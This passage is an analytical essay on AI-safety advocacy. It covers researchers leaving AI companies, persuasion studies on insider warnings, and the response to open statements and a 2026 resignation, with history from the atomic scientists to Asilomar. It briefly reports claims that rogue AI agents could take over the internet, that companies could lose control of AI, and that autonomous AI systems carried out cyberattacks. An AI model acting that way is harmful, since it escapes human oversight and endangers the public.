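He does not condemn people who stay, and he grants that they have far more information and resources than anyone outside. He also has his own interest in the question, since LawZero needs the same researchers. "What we and others like us lack is time, and people like you," he wrote.

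Benton left because he thinks the public will not demand restraint while it cannot see what happens inside the companies, where a loss of control over AI systems could go unnoticed by outsiders. At METR he hopes to show that independent checks are possible. Zarkesh recognised his own motivated reasoning only after he left, because he had been surrounded by intelligent, well-meaning people who shared his biases.

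Some people who know the arguments well have joined AI companies instead of leaving them. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the 2021 report on existential risk, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). The best reason for staying is that companies will go on building the systems for now, and somebody has to test them and object when they fail. If Robinson and everyone who shares his standards resign, OpenAI may have fewer people who would hold back the next unsafe model. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a failing organisation can complain or leave, and the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, which leaves fewer to complain. But Hirschman also saw that managers take complaints more seriously from people who might leave, so employees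 who rule out resigning lose some influence.

How much a resignation slows a company probably depends on the job. A capabilities researcher who resigns takes away scarce skills that the company needs to move faster. When a safety researcher resigns, the company may go just as fast with less protection, unless the safety work was helping it go faster, as sometimes happens. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Legg and Amodei, published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. They hoped it would help with alignment, and OpenAI later used the same approach to make ChatGPT useful enough to attract millions of customers. Bengio's appeal is addressed to people who prioritise safety, so it may draw out those whose departure would slow the companies least. An advocate who wants a slowdown has a stronger reason to approach worried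 capabilities researchers.

Zarkesh urges his former colleagues to spend more time with people elsewhere in the AI industry, which they could do without resigning, according to IT之家. He would also like Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more. He thinks OpenAI made a real gesture of good faith by publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which companies normally keep secret. Figures like these might help companies agree on how fast to advance, because each could see how quickly the others were improving. Zarkesh recognises that OpenAI may have chosen a measure that suits it, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. Any such agreement would still leave room for judgement, so the companies would need to trust one another to follow its intent.

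An employee who decides to stay risks making a series of compromises that each seem reasonable at the time, as each change in Anthropic's strategy presumably did to the people who made it. An advocate could ask the employee to write down now what would make them resign or object in public, and to leave a copy with a friend outside the company. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause when it revised its policy. The employee could revise a private promise just as easily, but would at least have to explain the change to the friend.

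## Do warnings from the people who built AI change other people's minds?

Someone who resigns from an AI company to warn about AI loses influence over colleagues and hopes to gain it over everyone else. Psychologists have studied how people respond to such speakers since the 1960s, but almost always on subjects other than AI. Since 2023, people have tried this kind of warning about AI in three open statements and one resignation, under conditions much less controlled than an experiment.

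### Speakers who argue against their own interest

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students what looked like a newspaper interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. In some versions the speaker wanted the authorities to have more power over criminals, and in others less. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for less power, which would have benefited him, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more.

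In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons a listener may distrust a speaker. The speaker's background may have slanted their view of the facts, or the speaker may be telling the audience what it wants to hear. Students received a political candidate's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. The speech changed more opinions when the students believed the candidate had a business background, or was addressing the company's supporters, than when they believed he was an environmentalist talking to environmentalists. In the first two cases, the students also thought him less biased.

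An AI researcher who calls AI dangerous is in much the same position as the candidate from business, because listeners expect people to speak well of their own industry. Both papers were published before psychologists routinely reported standardised effect sizes, and both tested students, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

People who trust a speaker can also rely on that trust instead of thinking about the argument. Joseph Priester and Richard Petty, in *Source Attributions and Persuasion* (1995), gave people strong or weak arguments from a speaker who seemed either honest or of doubtful honesty. Participants who did not usually enjoy thinking hard paid less attention to the quality of the argument when the speaker seemed honest. A warning from a trusted insider may therefore persuade people who could not explain the danger and who might easily be persuaded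 to change their minds again.

Evidence on people who have changed sides, however, suggests that they can be more persuasive. Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had once helped destroy genetically modified crops, publicly renounced his opposition to them in 2013. In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (2019), Benjamin Lyons and colleagues showed more than 650 American adults one of three clips from a talk he gave. In the first, he only argued for the crops. In the second, he also said that he used to oppose them, and in the third, he explained how he changed his mind. Both conversion clips improved attitudes to the crops more than the plain argument did, but the one with the longer explanation was no more effective than the other.

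Lyons and his colleagues had thought that viewers might trust Lynas more for admitting a damaging mistake, but viewers of the conversion clips did not rate him as more credible. They did rate his argument as stronger, possibly because a convert has to mention the opposing view, which may reassure viewers that he has considered it. If the same holds for AI, an advocate helping Hinton or Bengio prepare a talk should spend less time on their prizes and more on what they used to believe and why they changed their minds.

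### Telling people what the experts think

A warning signed by hundreds of researchers relies on their number as well as their standing. The closest well-tested case is the message that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tried it on 10,527 people in *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2024). They reported the results as *d*, the difference between people who saw the message and people who did not, divided by the standard deviation:

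| What they measured | *d* | Share of the comparison group below the average person who saw the message |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 54% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |

With no message, the figure in the last column would be 50%. People learned what scientists thought but mostly kept their own opinions. The effect on worry was small enough to be due to chance, and the message did not directly increase support for public action.

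Advocates have a weaker message about AI because AI researchers disagree about the risk. They can accurately say that a large minority of researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. That may still surprise people who think only cranks worry about such an outcome, but they will also learn that many experts are less concerned.

Experiments that put different names on the same AI warning are hard to find. Engagious (2026), an American firm that tests political messages, came fairly close. In its first round of research, it told respondents that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious did not test the same message with other names, so conservatives may have disliked the messengers, the claim or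 both. Respondents also supported all six policies presented to them, including a compulsory "kill switch" and stronger export controls on AI chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates of measures like these may therefore not need a famous messenger.

A proper test would randomly assign people to read nothing or to read the same short warning signed by a chief executive, a researcher who had given up company shares, a professor or nobody. It would have to be far larger than Field's experiment on AI experts. If changing the signatory shifted worry by 0.1 standard deviations, the test would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. For a shift of 0.05, it would need about 6,270. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people could therefore miss the effect.

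### Three open statements

The Future of Life Institute published its call for a six-month pause in March 2023, and the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in May. In October 2025 the institute organised the call to prohibit superintelligence that Hinton joined. TIME's Billy Perrigo listed Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, among its first 700 signers. No frontier company stopped training because of any of these statements, but newspapers covered them and politicians mentioned them in speeches.

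In April 2023, a group of European Parliament members drafting the EU's AI law cited the pause letter. They disagreed with some of its "more alarmist statements" but shared its main concern and asked for a world summit. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the May statement in her annual address. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in an October speech before the AI summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* contrasts these responses with an American government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021, neither of which listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI.

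A politician who quotes a warning finds it useful but may not have been persuaded by it. Sunak had met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis on 24 May 2023, six days before the statement came out, and his office's account of the meeting already mentioned existential threats. The chief executives probably influenced him more by meeting him than by signing the statement.

It is also hard to tell from polls whether the warnings changed people's minds. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed at about half for two years. Both 2023 statements came out during the rise, but ChatGPT was also in its first year. The concern was mostly about things other than extinction. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults three weeks after the pause letter, only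 4% named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction.

The 2025 statement came with a Future of Life Institute (2025) poll of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October. Half thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. A majority wanted AI at the level of human experts either never built or built only after it was shown to be safe and controllable. They answered before the statement appeared, so it cannot have caused their support. In the same month, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News found that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

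The statements look less influential in search data than in speeches. In the Seismic Foundation's paper, Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low through the pause letter, the May 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, then rose when newspapers reported on teenagers and others who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, above all Adam Raine. Coverage of Raine's death seems to have led more people to look up AI regulation than tens of thousands of signatures had.

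Search charts exaggerate this kind of contrast, though. Google Trends, the usual source, gives a term's share of all searches as a percentage of the highest point on the chart:

index = 100 × (share of searches that day ÷ highest share on the chart)

If daily searches for "AI extinction" rise from 1,000 to 10,000 after a statement, and another term on the chart peaks at a million, the line for "AI extinction" goes from 0.1 to 1 on a scale of 100, and the tenfold rise is barely visible. People who heard about the statement might also have searched for Hinton's name. Measured interest can also change oddly. It jumped for "AI risk" and "AI safety" on 5 June 2025 and dropped back on 2 August, and people who looked for a cause found nothing that fitted both dates. Still, a large popular reaction to the 2023 statements should have been visible somewhere, and Trippenbach and colleagues did not find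 one.

By March 2026 interest in the subject seemed to have faded. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) cited the pause letter's 30,000 signatures and concluded that people had moved on and were using AI to plan their children's birthday parties.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation posts had more than 70 million views on X by the following evening, according to a PBS NewsHour broadcast carried by OPB, and 169 million by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). X counts each time a post appears on a user's screen, so fewer people than that saw them. Earlier resignation posts drew far fewer views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and about 1 million in two days for Mrinank Sharma, who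 left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril". Leike was far more senior than Coxon, and Hinton, who had resigned in 2023, is more eminent than either.

Coxon also reached people who do not follow AI. The Daily Wire, a conservative site that thought the alarm was hysteria, noted his coverage in Variety, TIME and NBC News and his interview on Fox. Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, and that a friend who covers arts for a local news outlet asked Forlini what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

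Colleagues then backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The safety researcher Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the warning became "vastly more explosive" after Hubinger's post. The 1978 experiment suggests why. If someone has resigned, people can dismiss them as a disappointed employee, but Hubinger still worked for a company about to sell shares and had good reason to sound calm.

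On Saturday 12 September the chief executives joined in. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order of events:

- At 10 a.m. Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must pace the development of frontier models. He wrote that rogue AI agents could take over the whole internet in as little as six months.
- An hour later Musk, who had signed the pause letter in 2023 but had not joined the industry's own calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right."
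- At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.
- At 7 p.m. Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed the right way, though the details needed work.

Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. His essay nevertheless described how to continue building AI. Its best-known proposal is to give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so they can watch safety work from inside the company (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to it. Other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

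Attention to AI risk clearly rose that week. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge after Coxon's posts that the chief executives added to. It is less clear that opinion changed. In mid-September about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took a Politico poll published that week to mean that most Americans now believed the industry's warnings. But most Americans had also told YouGov something similar a year earlier, and the available polls asked different questions:

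| When | Reported by | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | SmarterArticles | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May and June 2026 | Jain | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Mid-September 2026 | The Express Tribune | There is at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | About two-thirds |
| Late September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

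The first two results differ by 26 points, and both came before Coxon resigned. The second poll covered registered voters and the first all adults, but that difference can hardly explain so large a gap, and neither can a sudden rise in optimism in early 2026. Wording alone can evidently change the result by more than one resignation plausibly could. Measuring the resignation's effect would require asking similar people the same question in late August and again in late September.

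### How much of this was due to Coxon?

The public was already turning against AI when Coxon's posts appeared. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than the previous April. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March, according to Lichtenberg. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and the attack on Hugging Face both came in July. Hinton, by contrast, resigned when most people were still amazed by ChatGPT.

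Timing is an obvious explanation for the 169 million views, and Sharma's case partly tests it. He resigned from the same company with a similar warning just as opinion on data centres was turning, and got less than a hundredth of the views. By September, the hack had happened, the backlash had grown, and a colleague as senior as Hubinger was willing to agree in public within hours. With one success and a handful of failures, nobody can tell which of these changes mattered most.

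Luck may have mattered as well. Lichtenberg uses two ideas from economics, availability cascades and information cascades. In an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more people repeat it. In an information cascade, people sensibly copy one another. Suppose each person has a private hunch about whether AI is dangerous, and hunches are right two times in three. The first two people both say publicly that it is. A third person with the opposite hunch should still agree with them, because two hunches outweigh one, and so should everyone afterwards. When the first two people agree, there is a one in five chance that both are wrong (1/9 ÷ 5/9), no matter how many people follow them.

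In a 2006 experiment on music, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed how arbitrary the results of a cascade can be. They sorted more than 14,000 people into separate online "worlds", where visitors could see how often others in their own world had downloaded each of 48 unknown songs. The best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded, but most of the others did well in some worlds and badly in others. Coxon's posts might likewise have got little attention under different circumstances. A true warning can spread through a cascade as easily as a false one, so the number of views is no evidence either way about AI. A cascade also explains the audience's beliefs better than Hubinger's, because he had his own information and wasn't just relying on a viral post.

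Even complete data would not give a single figure for Coxon's share of the attention his resignation received. Suppose attention would have been 10 units if he had resigned when the public was calm, 20 if the public had been anxious but he had stayed at Anthropic, and 100 with both together. Without his resignation, attention falls from 100 to 20, so he seems responsible for 80 units. Without the public's anxiety, it falls to 10, so the anxiety seems responsible for 90. These shares add up to 170, more than the total of 100, because most of the attention needed both. An advocate who copies Coxon's resignation therefore can't count on the same result.

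The chief executives' statements have the same problem. Anthropic had already proposed a collective industry slowdown in June, according to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Amodei is unlikely to have written 3,800 words of policy from scratch in four days, though he may have published them sooner because of Coxon. Musk is the best candidate for a real change of mind, since he had not joined the industry's own calls for a slowdown. But he had already signed the pause letter in 2023, and he was responding to Amodei, a rival whose agreement to slow down would also have helped Musk.

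### Congress, and the weeks afterwards

Sponsors of AI bills cite insiders. Bernie Sanders did so the day after Coxon resigned, and his co-sponsor in the House, Greg Casar of Texas, thought the researchers' warnings should be a major wake-up call for lawmakers, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. But the two had announced their plan to ban superintelligence the week before the resignation. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Semafor's Gold (2026) similarly found lawmakers "jolted awake", but the bill she describes as the only viable one before 2027, from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, was already in the works. Cruz, a conservative Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Insiders seem to have given these sponsors better arguments for bills they already wanted, and a greater sense of urgency about them.

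The ban was also already popular. Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, found that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported it, including 63% of Republicans, as Common Dreams reported. The firm released the figures the day after Coxon's posts, so it had almost certainly finished most of its interviews before them. About a week later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. The two polls are compatible if people think of ordinary AI when asked about "AI" and of something much more alarming when asked about superintelligence.

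IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, attributes the attention in Congress largely to a different cause, cyberattacks by autonomous AI systems. The two causes overlap because these attacks were part of Coxon's evidence. But a lawmaker who wants to protect hospitals from hackers may lose interest once a bill does that.

Three months is a short time to judge whether the attention has lasted. In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the November elections favoured candidates who backed AI regulation, and by the end of that month AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control. AI was still a political issue, whereas after 2023 it had largely disappeared from politics. But a newsletter about AI safety would carry such news whether or not wider attention had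 lasted, and most people's habits seem not to have changed. SmarterArticles describes a reader who sees the extinction warning and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. In early summer, only 6% of voters chose AI in response to Jain's question about their two most important issues. Repeating that question would give the most useful single measure of whether attention has lasted.

Coxon's warning also left people unsure what to do. Forlini complained that he named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no leader to remove, and published no documents. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and expected the fear to produce terrible policy. But he was mainly asking other researchers to consider calling for different conditions. The posts worked quite well for that audience, since several researchers spoke up, though a warning meant for the public would have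 needed a specific request, such as support for a particular bill. Forlini allows that the lack of detail may even have helped, because it let others voice unease without having to prove misconduct.

### Is the warning an advertisement?

Many critics believe that companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Anthropic was weeks from its share sale when Hubinger's post appeared, and some people read the post as "fear marketing". Listeners have a reason to believe a warning that goes against its author's interests. But if the warning raises Anthropic's share price, Hubinger is in the same position as the criminal in the 1966 experiment who asked for lighter punishment, because both stand to gain from being believed.

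Coxon has the best answer to the suspicion that these warnings are marketing. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", having left before he owned any of the company. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers express their fears more strongly in private than to the press, which is the opposite of what a marketing campaign would require. Reporters who had talked for months to dozens of people inside the companies found them "increasingly spooked", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). People were also giving these warnings before there were any products to sell.

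These replies work better for employees than for employers. A sincere warning can still be good advertising, and a company can decide how much warning to encourage. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's share sale looks costly, though he may have had other reasons for it, and Anthropic went ahead with its own sale. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the public as asking, if the technology is so dangerous, "why are you racing to build it?" Executives who want people to believe them could support a rule that would cost them money, whether or not their rivals liked it.

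Another complaint is that such warnings leave the industry in charge. If the people who built AI are the authorities on its dangers, they may also be trusted to choose the remedy, and they may choose one that suits large companies. David Sacks, formerly an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture". Amodei answers that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as they lead China, and that going further requires the involvement of other governments. His answer gives a reason to limit a slowdown, but not a reason why a company could not begin one.

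But lawmakers can believe insiders about the danger and ignore their advice on policy. Sanders quoted the people building AI in support of a bill to outlaw what they are building, which doesn't look like capture by the industry. For a private briefing of senators, he invited Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the independent researcher Ajeya Cotra, none of whom works for a frontier company. The complaint about capture has more force against the embedded evaluators, because the company can cancel their access badges. Three weeks after Amodei's essay, OpenAI dismissed the researcher who dealt with its outside evaluators, which strengthened that worry.

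AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates the effects of automated systems, makes the third charge, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that have already happened. It compares the warnings to Musk's 2013 proposal for a "hyperloop", a theoretical transport system that it says he promoted to block a high-speed railway in California. The worry is reasonable because attention is limited. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments that tested part of it directly. The 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

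The experiments measured what individuals worried about, whereas AlgorithmWatch is mainly concerned with governments, which have more trouble attending to two issues at once than a person does. In the autumn of 2026, at least, the two causes seem to have helped each other. Public Citizen, a consumer group with a long record of campaigning against corporate abuses, used Coxon's resignation to attack AI companies' safety failures in *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*. If Lichtenberg is right about the timing, though, anger about electricity bills and data centres helped the extinction warning more than the warning helped campaigns on those issues.

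## How have other movements chosen whom to address?

Organised warnings about AI began little more than twenty years ago, and most are too recent to judge. Older movements also had to choose audiences, and historians have had more time to debate what worked. Two tools help compare their choices.

In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, the sociologists McCarthy and Zald (1977) distinguished "adherents", who believe in a movement's goals, from "constituents", who give it money, labour, facilities or legitimacy, and a "bystander public", who watch without supporting or opposing it. By these definitions, the voters who expect AI to cause extinction but rank other issues higher are at best adherents. An organisation has to turn adherents into constituents before it can do much. It can also try to convert bystanders, but McCarthy and Zald warn that this uses scarce resources and may not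 bring in new ones. They drew mainly on American organisations of the left, so the warning may not hold elsewhere.

George Lakey and Martin Oppenheimer devised the other tool, the "spectrum of allies", while writing a manual for civil rights activists in the 1960s. Campaigners draw a half-circle, write "we" at one end and "they" at the other, and place every relevant group in a slice between them. In a successful campaign, groups move one step towards the "we" end. Sympathisers become active, neutral groups become sympathetic and mild opponents become neutral. The most extreme opponents need not move at all, as Lakey explains in Waging Nonviolence's *Know your allies, your opponents and everyone in between* (2012). He once used the tool with Indonesian students who had helped to overthrow President Suharto and were considering violence in their next campaign. After working out how each group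 would react, the students concluded that violence would lose them the allies they needed.

The tools give different advice about bystanders because McCarthy and Zald ask who will contribute resources to a movement, while Lakey also asks who will oppose it. A neutral group that contributes nothing may still matter if it would otherwise help the other side. An advocate who is short of money should probably start with people who already agree, and one who is short of votes should start with people nearer the middle. Neither tool comes with a test showing that campaigns do better when they use it.

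### The atomic scientists

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He went to Einstein because he doubted that his own political connections would get him noticed, according to EBSCO's *Albert Einstein's Letter to Franklin D. Roosevelt*. He first wanted to warn Belgium, which was mining uranium in the Congo and whose queen Einstein knew. Then Szilard met Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of President Roosevelt, who offered to take a letter to the president himself. Sachs thought that "no scientist could sell it to him", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). When they met on 11 October, Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about funding, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning, according to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*. Roosevelt then set up a committee to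 study uranium.

This is two-step influence with an extra step, and it got a decision from a president within about three months. Historians disagree about how much the decision mattered. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has "no doubt" that the letter was vital. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks the bomb might well have arrived at about the same time without it. By early 1941 the uranium committee had concluded that a bomb was possible but unlikely to be ready soon. The push to build one came from British scientists, who had worked out that it would be much easier than the Americans thought. They sent a physicist, Mark Oliphant, to say so, and he persuaded the science administrator Vannevar Bush, who took the work away from the committee. Wellerstein adds that the government exaggerated Einstein's part after the war by inserting copies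 of his letter into its official account of the project, because it was useful to have a famous pacifist on record as wanting the research.

Wellerstein's account fits the dates better. The letter got officials to consider a bomb, but another messenger with better technical evidence persuaded them to build one. Szilard's fear of a German bomb had helped start the American project, though Germany never came close to having a bomb. Fear of Google later helped start OpenAI in much the same way.

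By 1945 some of the scientists wanted to restrain the project. Seven of them at the University of Chicago, including Szilard, wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) under the physicist James Franck. They said they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware", but secrecy rules allowed them to tell only the government. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make it very hard to persuade other countries to accept international control, and proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island first. For officials who did not believe in international control, they argued that if an arms race was inevitable, the United States should keep the bomb hidden for as long as possible to extend its lead.

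Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide falsely told him that the secretary of war was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The committee advising on the bomb had already recommended using it without warning, and Franck's own laboratory director attached a note criticising the report. Four senior scientists, among them Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, then advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Szilard followed with a petition, which 69 people signed in Chicago and 67 at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. President Truman did not see it before the bombing.

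Franck's group had correctly predicted that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. But the group had no visible effect. They reached officials too late and asked them to give up something the government had spent years and a fortune to get. Officials who wanted scientific backing for the opposite course could get it from better-known scientists.

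The same people did much better a few months later. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large role in atomic research and punished leaks with prison. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported it, but many younger scientists did not. Hiroshima had revealed the bomb's existence, so they could now speak in public. According to the science writer Daniel Garisto, the four main laboratories agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that the scientists "talked and acted as if they were the world's guilty men". The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how the League of Women Voters, a large union federation and the Farm Bureau joined them. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. The law he signed in August 1946 put a civilian commission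 in charge, though with a military liaison committee and strict secrecy.

Historians mostly credit the scientists for this. The scientists had advantages that Franck had lacked. Many legislators were undecided, and people were eager to meet those who had built the bomb. The scientists had a particular bill to oppose and soon a rival bill to support, and they were not asking the country to give up its bomb. In Lakey's terms, they moved the undecided slices of Congress. They did not move General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project and whom Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists as an opponent of the rival bill.

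Their larger aim was international control, and they sought the general public's support for it. In October 1945 only 17% of Americans wanted to put the making of atomic bombs under the United Nations Security Council, and 85% approved of having used them. The scientists asked the advertising industry for help, and from late summer 1946 radio announcers read warnings during popular shows, including Bob Hope's. One warning compared ignorance about the atom to sitting on a keg of dynamite. But the announcers asked listeners only to stay informed and form discussion groups. According to the journalist Wendy Melillo's *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans* (2023), the scientists could not agree on what else to ask for and could not pay for a pamphlet to explain more. She calls the campaign a missed chance to prevent the arms race, which probably overstates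 what it could have achieved, since a well-informed American public could not have made Stalin accept inspectors.

### Pugwash, fallout and missile defence

The physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) recalls in *Not just Oppenheimer* that most of the scientists went back to their research and their influence soon faded. In 1957 a group of scientists from both sides of the Cold War decided to address each other instead. They met in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash, and the Pugwash Conferences have continued ever since. The organisers chose scientists because governments on both sides already consulted them, and because they could talk without committing anyone. The work was also cheap. The American branch thought it needed $50,000 in 1963 and usually had to manage on about half that, according to Karnofsky (2019) in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*.

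By then the public had its own reason to worry about the bomb. In 1954 fallout from an American test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Volunteers in St Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth, in which researchers easily found radioactive strontium. The chemist Linus Pauling and his allies got 11,000 scientists to sign a petition against testing in the atmosphere. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, instead appealed directly to the country's leader, Nikita Khrushchev, telling him in 1961 that most of the planned large tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

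Khrushchev and President Kennedy banned tests everywhere but underground two years later, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both of them. Historians disagree about how much public alarm, Pugwash and the crisis each contributed. But the two countries went on testing underground, and a presentation published by Pugwash (2025) describes the ban as an environmental treaty, not an arms-control one. The treaty dealt with the fallout that people had objected to. This somewhat supports Anton Leicht's worry that a campaign on a more popular issue will produce a law about that issue.

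Pugwash's strongest claim to influence is the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists had come to think such defences dangerous, because a rival can respond by building more missiles. Defences also reward striking first, since they can more easily stop the weakened retaliation that follows. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, tests the claim that these scientists convinced Soviet colleagues, who then convinced Soviet leaders. The evidence that they convinced their colleagues is strong. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. The evidence that those colleagues convinced Soviet leaders is weak, since few records survive of the advice the leaders got. Rani thinks it about equally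 likely that the leaders had simply decided that missile defence would not work and that they would lose nothing by limiting it.

Participants were more confident about Pugwash's influence. A 1972 assessment by Mikhail Millionshchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which ICTP summarises, traces six treaties to Pugwash proposals, but Millionshchikov had taken part in the talks, so he was not a neutral judge.

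In the United States, the decisive allies were suburban homeowners. The government planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors near major cities, and people living close to the sites were afraid of accidents, which gave members of Congress a reason to care. Two senior government advisers, Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, then gave Congress arguments against the system by explaining in *Scientific American* how an enemy could fool it with decoys. The Senate kept the funding only on the vice-president's tie-breaking vote, after which the Nixon administration decided to bargain the system away.

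### The biologists at Asilomar

Molecular biologists in the 1970s addressed mainly one another. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some of them feared creating a dangerous microbe by accident. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

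The following February about 150 people, nearly all of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. A few lawyers and some journalists also attended. The meeting replaced the pause with graded rules, which required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made a version of these rules a condition of its grants.

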